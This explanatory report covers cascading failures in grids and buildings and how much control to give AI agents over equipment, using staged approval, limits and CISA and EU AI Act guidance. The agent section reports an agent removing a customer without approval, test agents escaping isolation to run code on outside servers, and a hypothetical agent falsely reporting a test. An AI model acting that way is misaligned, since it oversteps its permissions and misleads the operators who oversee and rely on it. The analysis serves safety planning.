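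### Thermostats that follow similar schedules

A rebound can happen without any instruction from the electricity company. Many smart thermostats let a house cool down overnight and heat it again before people wake up. S&P Global (2022) reported on Cornell University research that found that, as more homes install electric heat pumps, thousands of these thermostats in one city could act together without anyone intending it.

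The researchers used data volunteered by owners of Ecobee thermostats. According to Utility Dive, the average morning peak in heating demand was 40 percent higher than in earlier estimates, which had left out the reheating that follows automated night-time settings. The figure does not compare the same homes with and without smart thermostats, so some of the difference may come from the kind of household that buys an Ecobee and shares its data.

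Max Zhang, one of the researchers, distinguished two problems. Heat pumps that start at exactly the same moment can cause trouble on a small local network, which Cornell's graduate housing complex avoids with a random delay. The broader morning peak is harder to reduce, since thousands of homes still need heat during the same few hours. In the air-conditioner example, too, a short delay smoothed the jump but left the peak. Zhang's solution for the morning peak was much better insulation, though he said in 2022 that there were too few heat pumps for it to be a problem yet.

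### The 50.2-hertz rule in Germany

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Under requirements that Germany introduced in 2005 and 2006, inverters and other generators on local low-voltage networks had to switch off immediately if grid frequency, normally 50 hertz, rose to 50.2. This was reasonable for a handful of small generators, because high frequency means there is too much generation. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, noted in 2012 that solar power had been negligible when the rule was written. By 2012, Germany had about 31,000 megawatts of it, around 70 percent of it on low-voltage networks.

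A disturbance that pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz could therefore have turned a modest surplus into a severe shortage. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* compares the capacity at risk to 9 to 13 large power stations. The reserves of the connected European grid could cover a loss of at most 3,000 megawatts.

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by FNN, a German body that writes technical rules for power networks, proposed that some inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rises. Others would still switch off completely, but at different frequencies depending on their type. Gradual reduction is smoother, but staggering the thresholds requires only changing existing settings. The study estimated that about two-thirds of the retrofit would use staggering.

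A hypothetical example shows why staggering works here. Suppose 9,000 megawatts of solar power is set to switch off at 50.2 hertz, and a surplus of 1,500 megawatts pushes the frequency up to that threshold. It all switches off, leaving a shortage of 7,500 megawatts, two and a half times the reserve. Suppose instead that engineers divide the inverters into nine groups of 1,000 megawatts, with thresholds 0.1 hertz apart. The first group to switch off reduces the surplus to 500 megawatts. If the frequency still reaches the next threshold, the second group switches off too, creating a shortage of 500 megawatts, which the reserve can cover. The frequency then stops rising and the other seven groups stay connected. Each group has to be smaller than the reserve, and its disconnection has to push the frequency back towards normal. The high-voltage trips in Spain instead pushed the voltage further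 from normal.

FNN estimated that about 315,000 solar systems, totaling about 9,000 megawatts, needed new settings. Small rooftop systems of up to 10 kilowatts were exempt. The work would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system, and take about three years. Technicians had to visit most systems because they could often change the settings remotely only on installations much larger than 100 kilowatts.

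An ordinance of July 2012 made the retrofit compulsory, at the network operators' expense. The operators published a list of the new frequency for each type of inverter. According to their *System Stability Regulation* page, some inverters displayed a different type name from the one listed, so the operators had to add the alternative names. Technicians had converted 200,000 systems by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). One group of 90,000 had run late because the work involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

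pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* says that the older systems above 10 kilowatts now switch off at different frequencies, while newer ones reduce their output gradually. Germany acted on a calculated risk and not after a blackout, so the case says more about the cost of removing a shared threshold than about the damage one would do.

### Solar farms that respond to the same price

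When the wholesale price of electricity falls below zero, solar farms exposed to that price have to pay to deliver power, so their owners all have good reason to stop immediately.

ENTSO-E (2026) lists rapid reductions in output among the many factors behind the blackout in Spain and Portugal. The briefing for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) adds that some generators without ramp limits changed their output almost instantly. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel gave a fast cut in solar output after negative prices as an example of behaviour that stresses the grid. The danger is greater for plants at a fixed power factor, which absorb less reactive power as their output falls. The example illustrates a general risk and is not a finding that negative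 prices caused the cuts just before the blackout.

Five months later, in late September 2025, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reported similar behaviour. For two weeks, abrupt voltage changes had coincided with abrupt changes in the output of fixed-power-factor plants. According to pv magazine, the voltage stayed within its limits, but the operator warned that such changes could make generators or customers disconnect. CNMC's *Resolución de 20 de octubre de 2025* (2025), an order from the Spanish market regulator, records the operator's explanation that many plants could now change their output within seconds, almost in a single step. The operator also said that plants traded more actively, especially after the market introduced 15-minute trading periods.

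A shared timetable can cause problems even when prices are normal. EPRI notes that schedule changes at the top of the hour have historically contributed to grid oscillations.

Ramp limits deal with this by making each plant change its output gradually. On 1 October the operator told control centres which ramps renewable, waste and cogeneration plants had to follow. The regulator then required plants qualified for automatic frequency regulation to follow the ramps even when they were not offering that service.

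A ramp can cost the owner little. If a 100-megawatt solar farm shuts down steadily over ten minutes instead of at once when the price is minus €10 per megawatt-hour, it delivers about 8 extra megawatt-hours and pays about €83. Unlike a random delay, a ramp limit also helps when one plant is large enough to disturb the grid by itself, because the same total change happens slowly enough for voltage-control equipment to respond.

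Companies in the Spanish market objected that the operator had not been open about the exact causes, and they expected higher costs and more wasted renewable power. After three months, CNMC's *Resolución por la que se modifican los procedimientos de operación eléctricos* (2026) reported no increase in the monitored balancing costs, but said the weather might have helped. The government's energy department said experience had confirmed the measures were effective. The evidence for this is weak because the regulator had suspected from the start that low autumn demand contributed to the problem, and the trial ran into winter.

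The regulator describes ramps for every generator, combined with active voltage control, as the most effective option, but this would require investment in new equipment at older plants. In January 2026, the regulator temporarily renewed the narrower measures, with a review due within a year (CNMC, 2026).

### Controllers that undo each other's work

Random delays and ramp limits do not resolve conflicts between controllers with different goals. *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (Sorell and Herrlin, 2017) describes a conflict that was once common in computer rooms, in which one cooling unit removed moisture from the air while another in the same room added it.

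Each unit could have been operating as instructed. Relative humidity measures how much moisture the air contains as a share of what it could hold at that temperature, and warm air can hold more. Suppose two units are both set to keep relative humidity between 40 and 55 percent, the range the industry recommended in 2004. The air's moisture content is the same throughout the room, but its temperature is 20°C near one unit and 28°C near the other. The first unit reads 56 percent and starts drying the air, while the second reads 35 percent and starts humidifying it. Neither can keep its reading within the range because the room's temperature is uneven.

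Sorell and Herrlin recommend controlling the dew point, the temperature at which moisture condenses out of the air. It is nearly the same everywhere in a well-designed room, so the units' readings agree. They also favour a wide dead band, a range in which no unit humidifies or dehumidifies. They warn that control is more likely to be inefficient and unstable if humidifying and dehumidifying can overlap. The current recommended range runs from a dew point of about −9°C up to 15°C, with relative humidity no higher than 60 percent. Both units in the example would stay idle.

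Another remedy is to have fewer units in control. *Make humidification adjustments*, from the US government's Energy Star efficiency programme, suggests using two units far apart to control humidity, or just one in a small data centre.

The US Department of Energy (2013) reports that a data centre on its Savannah River site saved about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours a year after work that cost about $25,000. Engineers switched off the humidifiers and three cooling units, stopped reheating cooled air with electric heaters and adjusted the airflow through the floor. At the stated electricity price, the saving is worth about $63,000 a year, so the work would pay for itself in about five months, not the department's figure of two and a half. The total covers all four changes, so it doesn't show how much energy the units had wasted by working against each other.

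Two controllers can also send opposing commands to the same actuator. In a hypothetical office, an air-quality controller opens a ventilation damper to bring in fresh air, and an energy controller closes it to save heat. If each sends one command a minute, the damper moves 2,880 times a day. A damper built for 100,000 movements would wear out in about 35 days.

The remedy is to give each actuator one arbiter, a program that receives every request and is the only one able to command the device. The arbiter needs a rule for choosing between requests. With a fixed order of priority, such as smoke control first, then air quality, then energy, engineers can work out the result of any combination of requests in advance. An arbiter that weighed the goals against one another might find a better compromise, but its choices would be harder to check.

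Priority works best when controllers request ranges instead of exact positions. If the air-quality controller requests that the damper be at least 30 percent open, the energy controller can choose 30 percent and meet both goals. A request for exactly 60 percent would leave the energy controller nothing to adjust. A faulty sensor at the top of the priority order can also block every controller below it, so the arbiter should report any high-priority request that lasts unusually long.

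Each humidifier had only one controller, and the controllers affected each other through the shared air, so an arbiter for each actuator would not have stopped the conflict over humidity. To find such conflicts, an engineer can list every controller that can change a given quantity, such as humidity or voltage, and then search the logs for times when two of them pushed it in opposite directions.

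### When to coordinate centrally

Local rules are enough when each device can measure the condition it needs to respond to. An inverter can measure grid frequency, and a thermostat can measure room temperature, but an air conditioner cannot measure the load on its neighbourhood's power line. Suppose that line can supply only 16 megawatts of air conditioning after the hypothetical pause. The rule that let each unit run for 10 minutes in every 15 would overload it by 4 megawatts. A central coordinator that measured the line's load could let only as many units run as the line could supply, starting with homes where vulnerable people live. Recovery would then take about three hours.

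Coordinating devices centrally may not reduce peaks in demand. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) describes a pilot in which a central system decided when to block heat pumps and water heaters in homes. On winter days, peaks were on average 2 to 5 kilowatts lower than under ripple control, an older method that switches groups of devices with a signal sent along the power lines. They were no lower than when the devices ran freely. At the two highest points on one day, the system was blocking several devices, but too few to prevent the peaks. No participant reported unwanted temperature changes, so more blocking might have been possible.

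A central coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it crashes during the pause, 10,000 air conditioners may stay off or all restart at once, depending on how they behave without it. If it sends a wrong command, every device receives it, and even a correct command can synchronise them. A backup coordinator protects against a crash, but if both are active at once, they may issue conflicting commands, so only one should be able to command the devices at a time.

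Bendtsen and Sridharan's algorithm needs no coordinator, because each unit adjusts its own cycle without communicating with the others. They prove that a group of identical units will stop cycling in sync, and their simulations suggest that a mixed group will too. However, such an algorithm cannot keep the load on a particular line below its limit.

Many systems can combine the two approaches. In the air-conditioner example, the coordinator could update a limit on running time every few minutes, while each unit chose a random starting time and refused any pause longer than an hour. If the coordinator failed, the units could keep their last limit or use a cautious default, and they would still not all start at once. Random delays also suit AI agents that share a model, because such agents may respond alike to the same data. Each device needs to generate its delay from a different starting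 number, because devices that use the same one will all choose the same delay.

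## Deciding how much control to give an AI agent

An air conditioner with a random delay can only start or stop, but an AI agent with access to the same building might also change temperature targets, rewrite schedules and silence alarms. The owner has to decide which of these actions to allow. Learned controllers have saved energy while running cooling plants, but they were allowed only a short list of actions. Language-model agents can do far more, and most of what engineers know about their failures comes from software that doesn't control machinery.

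### What changes when a learned model decides

A protective relay can do little except open a breaker, but an agent can issue any command its login allows, in any order, including combinations nobody considered when setting up the account. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, described an agent that carried out a user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their isolation and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Neither of these field cases involved physical equipment. It is an inference that an agent might misuse access to pumps or breakers in the same way,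 but a reasonable one, because it would send those commands through software too.

A relay set to trip at 70 percent of normal voltage does so in any weather. However, a learned model that works well within the range of its training data can give bad answers outside it, with no warning in the output. For example, a hypothetical cooling model trained on summers of up to 35°C might make poor control decisions at 40°C, when the chillers have the least spare capacity.

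The field evidence for such errors comes from vehicles. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planning software pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. The error passed from one module to the next inside a single vehicle. The account doesn't establish that the scene was missing from the training data, so it is better evidence of how an error spreads than of why it arose.

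Even ordinary changes at a plant can create conditions that a model wasn't trained on. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cyber-security agency CISA with other US agencies and partners from six countries, warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate.

Concerns about AI agents' response times are based mostly on argument. CISA notes that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of industrial control and that cloud connections can add delay, but it gives no measurements. A language model takes longer when it writes a longer plan or calls more tools, so a site's delay budget needs to allow for the agent's longest measured response time.

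Developers also build randomness into most language models, so the same readings can produce different commands. Testing an agent on a scenario therefore takes many runs, whereas a fixed rule needs only one. If an agent gives a dangerous command in 1 run out of 100 on average, 100 independent test runs of the same scenario have a 37 percent chance of missing it. Cutting that chance to 5 percent takes about 300 runs.

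#### False statements that other agents use

A language model can write a false statement that reads like a true one, whereas a faulty sensor often gives an implausible reading. Suppose a plant's maintenance agent reports that the standby chiller passed a test that nobody ran. A scheduling agent then takes another chiller out of service and an energy agent raises the load on the rest, both of which would be sensible decisions if the report were true.

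Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, argue that small early mistakes can compound over long tasks. If each step is 99 percent reliable and errors are independent, a 50-step task has a 61 percent chance of finishing without an error. They propose checkpoints between the layers of an AI system, such as between a model and the agent that plans with it, so that the agent uses the model's output only after the output passes set tests. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, gives cascading failures their own category in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The category covers how a fault spreads and grows between agents, whether it began as a false statement, a corrupted tool or an attack. Both publications rely on reasoning about how such systems work, not on a count of failures.

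In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave teams of language-model agents tasks such as writing code, solving mathematical problems and translating. They then made an agent faulty, or put errors into its messages, and compared the results with those of the same team working normally. Performance fell by 5.5 percent when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the other two arrangements they tried.

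How the agents are arranged therefore affects how much damage one of them does, much as the arrangement of links affected the averaging controllers. But these agents exchanged text and ran no equipment, so a reviewer could correct a mistake such as a wrong translation later. When agents run equipment, a chiller may overload and trip before anyone reads the message that caused it.

#### Mistakes that agents share

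A second agent is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, as did the more accurate models from different companies. Buying a checking agent from a second supplier therefore gives an owner some protection, but less than if the two agents' errors were independent.

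Many copies of one model could also cause a common-cause failure, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one model runs 200 buildings and can change the demand of each by 150 kilowatts. If it misread a forecast, demand could shift by 30 megawatts at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a smart grid, where trading agents follow one another and make the energy market volatile. The scenario was constructed to identify risks, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. The evidence for shared errors comes from experiments, but the claim that they could cause a physical failure still rests on argument.

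### Where learned control has worked

DeepMind, Google's AI company, reported in 2016 that learned models had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40 percent. At first the system only recommended settings for operators to carry out, but by 2018 it was acting directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would save the most energy within its safety limits. The local control system checked each choice against its own limits before carrying it out, and operators could take over at any time. Energy savings averaged around 30 percent.

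Similar methods later worked at other sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials at two facilities that saved about 9 and 13 percent of energy. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained a controller on a working data centre's past records, so it did not have to learn by trying risky actions on live equipment. Over 2,000 hours of running the air-cooling units, it used 14 to 21 percent less energy for cooling than conventional control and never broke a safety or operating limit.

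This is good evidence that a learned controller can beat a conventional one at a narrow task. The savings are hard to compare between sites because they depend on how well the old controls worked. Companies also have more reason to publish a successful trial than a failed one.

The clean safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. A controller that broke a limit at random once every 28 days on average would still have a 5 percent chance of finishing a 2,000-hour trial without a violation. Ruling out an average of more than one violation a year with 95 percent confidence would take about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a violation. Thirty sites could accumulate those hours in about five weeks, but if they all ran the same model through the same mild spring, the combined record would be little help in predicting how the controller would behave in a heatwave.

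None of these trials used a language-model agent. Their controllers chose values for a fixed set of equipment settings, so engineers could list every action in advance. The trials measured energy and temperature in ordinary operation and did not test how the controller would behave while its power supply, network or neighbouring systems were failing.

### What the incident record shows

There appears to be no public account of an AI agent starting a cascade through physical systems. In the closest cases, a learned system either harmed something nearby, as the San Francisco robotaxi did, or worsened an existing failure, as robotaxis did when they stopped in that city's streets during a power cut. Yang and colleagues also mention a humanoid robot that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment, but the damage did not spread to other systems.

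Few agents have had direct control of important equipment, so the lack of a known case doesn't show that they are safe. Investigators might also miss a case. CISA advises owners to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Without such a log, an investigator may see only that an authorised account sent a command.

People also speculate about AI's role in failures before there is enough evidence, as happened after a series of US outages in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed on the 12th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide on the 13th, and customers of several large banks lost access to their accounts on the 16th. That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that AI might be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's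 Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026), he was repeating the view of a contact he would not name, who suggested that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm slower systems. Mullin also relayed CISA's assessment that the incidents were unrelated, and he did not identify any program as the cause of an outage.

#### The router in Arkansas

The FAA's explanation involves conventional equipment. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor upgrading the agency's network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the technician "ultimately forced it through".

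WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that the new router sent out thousands of connection attempts, which overwhelmed the older routers that regulate radar and communications signals. Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights reported intermittent signals, at times on both their main and backup lines. The FAA stopped departures as a precaution. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Traffic began to resume nearly five hours after the trouble started.

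WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* quotes a statement in which L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. This account and Bedford's could both be right, since a forced installation could expose an incompatibility that was already there. Bedford himself called the problem "a dormant vulnerability". The FAA is still evaluating its analysis, and FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the agency has disabled a suspect function on about 60 other routers.

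#### The other outages

Microsoft found that its outage resulted from a combination of a software bug dating from July that affected the servers that receive requests for its services, extra traffic that had moved to those servers, and a temporary loss of some of their capacity. As they overloaded, more than 80 percent of the servers in the affected group stopped responding. Microsoft reported no sign of AI involvement. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" that was "not cyber-related", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*.

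AI might still have contributed indirectly. TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026) reports industry specialists' view that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies install emergency fixes without enough testing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. The theory is plausible in general but fits the FAA case badly, because the router was part of a planned upgrade. The published accounts of the Microsoft and JPMorgan bugs do not show whether a rushed fix introduced either one.

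Predictions of an AI-caused shutdown go beyond this record. In February 2026, the consultancy Gartner forecast that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast may be right, but it is the judgement of a firm that sells advice on such risks, and engineers cannot use it as a failure rate.

### Four stages of approval

An owner who has no reliable failure rate for an agent can give it control in stages and collect evidence at each one. CISA recommends first considering whether established technology would meet the need. If a fixed schedule would save nearly as much energy, the owner can use that instead of the agent. If not, the owner could approve the agent's control as follows.

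| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Grounds for going back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe only | Read data and record what it would have done | Safe proposals in normal operation and in replays of past disturbances | Unsafe or unexplained proposals, which send it back to offline tests |
| Advise | Recommend actions to an operator | Better results than the existing controls, and operators who catch planted errors | Too many false alarms, or operators who approve without checking |
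| Act within fixed limits | Change listed settings by limited amounts | Safety at the worst permitted settings, a tested return to conventional control, and a long record without violations | Missed deadlines, repeated contact with the limits, or a change to the model or plant |
| Act more widely | Use more settings or run more sites, added one at a time | The same evidence for each addition, and a check of the combined effect | Any of the above, or staff who can no longer run the plant without the agent |

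#### Observing and advising

The agent should have no route for sending commands while it is only observing. CISA favours having the control network push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing access to that network. Engineers can compare the agent's proposals with what the existing controller did, and replay events such as the six voltage dips of July 2024.

Observing what an agent would do, without letting it act, doesn't show how it would handle the results of its own actions. If the agent would have closed a valve that the real controller left open, the next reading still comes from a plant with the valve open. Engineers need a simulator to test this, and then a test rig with real controllers. CISA likewise recommends moving from simple tests to realistic ones outside production before any trial on the live plant.

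The owner should write down the pass mark before the trial starts, because a target chosen afterwards could be set to match whatever the agent achieved. CISA gives a fictional example of an AI system that has to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner wants 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, with few false alarms.

An AI agent that advises operators can seem accurate and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. In a hypothetical plant, 10 out of 10,000 readings come from a real fault. The agent flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the healthy readings. That still produces about 200 false alarms, or about 22 for every correct one, and operators would soon learn to dismiss the agent's alarms. CISA therefore asks owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

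Operators can also make the opposite mistake and approve everything. A high approval rate might mean the advice is excellent or nobody is reading it. To tell the difference, the owner can plant wrong recommendations in a simulator exercise and count how many the operators reject. If they catch only 3 out of 20, human approval adds very little protection, and the owner should not count it as a safeguard at the next stage.

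#### Acting within limits

Limits on an agent's settings let an engineer check the controller without predicting which settings it will choose. Suppose an agent can set a server room's chilled water anywhere from 7 to 10°C and its fans anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of full speed. The worst case for overheating is the warmest water with the slowest fans. If the room stays cool enough at those settings on the hottest expected day with the servers fully loaded, the agent cannot overheat it by holding any permitted pair of settings constant. If it does not, the engineer can narrow the ranges.

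That test covers steady settings, but an agent could also swing between extremes and wear out the equipment or disturb other systems. A rate limit, such as half a degree every ten minutes, prevents rapid swings. Each added setting doubles the number of extreme combinations to test, so five settings, each with a high and a low limit, have 32. A simulator can easily run through all of them, but a plant cannot. Something outside the agent has to enforce the limits, so that the agent cannot change them.

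The owner needs to test the return to conventional control just as carefully. In the server room, a fixed-rule controller could take over if the temperature passed 26°C or the agent missed an update. It would have to be running already, with current readings, and the trigger would have to leave it enough time to cool the room. Staff also need practice, perhaps one shift a month without the agent. CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose the skill to operate equipment by hand.

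A new version of the model counts as a new controller, even if the supplier calls it a minor update. It should go back to observation and repeat the replays before it acts again. The owner therefore needs a contract that forbids the supplier from changing the model without notice. A new chiller or a changed production line is also a reason to return to observation, because the old record no longer describes the plant.

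#### Acting more widely

Engineers should widen an agent's control one permission at a time, so that they can trace a new problem to the latest change. Success at one site is useful evidence that the agent will work at a second site with similar equipment, but it doesn't show what happens when both sites act together. The owner of the 200 buildings that share a model would have to ask the grid operator whether the local network could withstand a 30-megawatt change, or else stagger the buildings' actions.

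Some agents should never be given control of actions that are hard to reverse, such as venting a tank or disconnecting a hospital ward, because a good record with other actions is weak evidence that an agent can choose the right moment for these. An owner can leave them permanently to people or fixed-rule equipment and still get most of the benefit of using an agent, since the energy savings in the cooling trials came from routine adjustments.

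### Guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's guidance supports most of this approach, though it does not set out the same four stages. It advises owners to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control, keep an inventory of AI components and the systems that rely on them, and limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the threshold values to each owner.

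CISA's guidance is stricter on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It places predictive models mainly in the layers close to the equipment and language models mainly in business networks. On that view, a language-model agent might plan maintenance or suggest a temperature target, but a conventional device would decide when to trip the chiller. CISA also says unreliable AI could increase the risk of cascading failure because automated actions become more tightly coupled.

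The advice on human involvement is harder to apply. CISA wants people in the loop partly because AI may be too slow or unsafe by itself, but it also warns that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice. People can still approve the limits for fast processes in advance, and CISA partly provides for this by suggesting safety thresholds that call for human intervention.

The Australian Signals Directorate's newer guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA and other partners, covers agents in all kinds of organisation. In presenting it, the Directorate advised organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks, and CISA (2026) warned against giving them broad access to critical systems. An owner who followed this guidance literally would stop at the advice stage for most important equipment. That is a sensible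 default for language-model agents today, but it seems too cautious for a narrow learned controller with a long record and tested limits.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these precautions compulsory. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component used to run critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records, build in automatic logging and make the system suitably accurate and robust. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stop it safely. Organisations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

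These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, so older installations may not be covered, as with the ride-through rules in Texas.

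The Act's duties depend on the system's intended purpose, whereas a staged approval depends on how many actions the agent can take. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An agent that adjusts a power station's cooling to save energy may not fit that description, even though its mistakes could trip the station. The Act's formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people or property. An owner who is unsure should look at what the agent could disconnect, because a cascade can start from equipment that nobody classified as a safety component.

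Suppliers in this category can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. But the Act requires them to report serious incidents, within two days if AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If this requirement works, the reports could begin to fill the gap in the incident record, though a cascade that operators reversed within a few hours might not count as irreversible.

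## Estimating and testing how far a failure would spread

Engineers can estimate how far a failure would spread by removing components from a model, using data from past outages, or deliberately causing faults in a test. The quick methods need little information but leave out most of the ways a cascade can grow. Slower methods include more of these, but they take too long to run for every combination of faults.

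### Removing one component at a time

Grid operators rely heavily on the N-1 test, where N is the number of components. Software removes one line, generator or transformer from a model of the grid's present state and calculates how power would flow through the rest. The grid passes for that component if no remaining line is overloaded and every voltage stays within its limits. The software then puts the component back and removes the next one. The earlier rule that each of *n* pumps can run at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of capacity is an N-1 test for machines that share a load.

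Removing one component at a time keeps the number of calculations manageable. A hypothetical grid with 2,000 components needs 2,000 calculations, but it has almost 2 million possible pairs and 1.3 billion sets of three. If each calculation takes a twentieth of a second, the single losses take under two minutes, the pairs 28 hours, and the sets of three about two years. Operators therefore add only a few pairs that seem likely to fail together, such as two circuits on the same towers.

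According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators' calculations showed that Spain's grid was N-1 secure throughout the morning of the April 2025 blackout. The first large loss was a transformer carrying 355 megawatts, about 1.4 percent of the load that Spain lost in the blackout. The calculations could have been correct and still given no warning, because an N-1 calculation for that transformer would normally leave every other generator connected. To find the cascade, the software would have had to use each plant's real trip setting and keep recalculating as more plants tripped.

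Red Eléctrica (2025), which has an interest in how others see its role, reported that its daily calculations always assumed that generators met their legal obligations. But Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips broke the applicable requirements. ENTSO-E also lists oscillations among the causes, and these don't appear in a calculation that compares steady conditions before and after a loss.

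An engineer can improve the test by treating all the equipment that would disconnect together as one component. In Virginia, losing any one data centre would have been a small event, but dip counters with the same setting disconnected about 1,260 megawatts of load at once in July 2024. Adding each such group to the list requires only a few more calculations, but collecting the settings is hard.

### Counting how many failures each one causes

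An N-1 test shows whether a system survives a loss, but not how much else would fail if it didn't. A branching model gives a rough answer. Suppose each failure causes *r* others on average. One initial failure then causes *r* failures at the next stage, *r*² at the one after, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the average total, including the initial failure, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

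The other columns in this table are based on the assumption that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice when many components each have a small chance of failing.

| *r* | Average total | Chance that nothing follows the initial failure | Standard deviation of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61 percent | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45 percent | 10 |
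| 0.9 | 10 | 41 percent | 30 |

Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average damage, so when *r* is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the predicted damage. The average is also a poor guide to any one event. At 0.9, two failures in five cause no others, while a few cause dozens or hundreds. An operator could therefore see a long run of harmless faults even when *r* is high.

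Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, estimated *r* from 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They treated a gap of more than an hour between outages as the start of a new cascade, and a shorter gap of more than a minute as the start of a new stage in the same cascade. The first stages contained 6,254 outages in total and the second stages 1,143, so *r* from the first stage to the second was 1,143/6,254, or 0.18. The average over all the steps was 0.29.

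However, *r* rose as the cascades went on, from 0.38 at the second step to 0.52 at the third and 0.68 at the fourth, then varied around 0.75. The average is low because most outages happen early. If *r* had stayed at 0.29, the utility would have recorded about 0.03 outages at the tenth step over the decade, but it recorded 31. On these figures, an initial outage led to about 0.4 others in total, while an outage at the fourth step or later led to about three.

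Dobson and Carreras conclude that reducing the spread early is more effective than reducing it late. Halving the first value of *r* would halve the number of outages at every later step, but halving all the values from the fifth step onwards would prevent only about 15 percent of the outages that follow the initial ones. Their branching model, which used the rising values, closely matched the range of cascade sizes in the records, though this is a weak test because the values came from the same records.

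Outages that happen close together don't necessarily cause one another. A storm can bring down several lines separately, which is a common-cause failure. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, examined how much coincidence alone could contribute. Their 14 years of records contained 10,942 outages in 6,687 cascades, 84 percent of which ended at the first stage. When they gave the outages random times, the average *r* fell from 0.28 to 0.08. They estimated that about 6 percent of the outages after the initial one were unrelated to it. This check accounts for coincidences but not for outages with a common cause, such as a storm.

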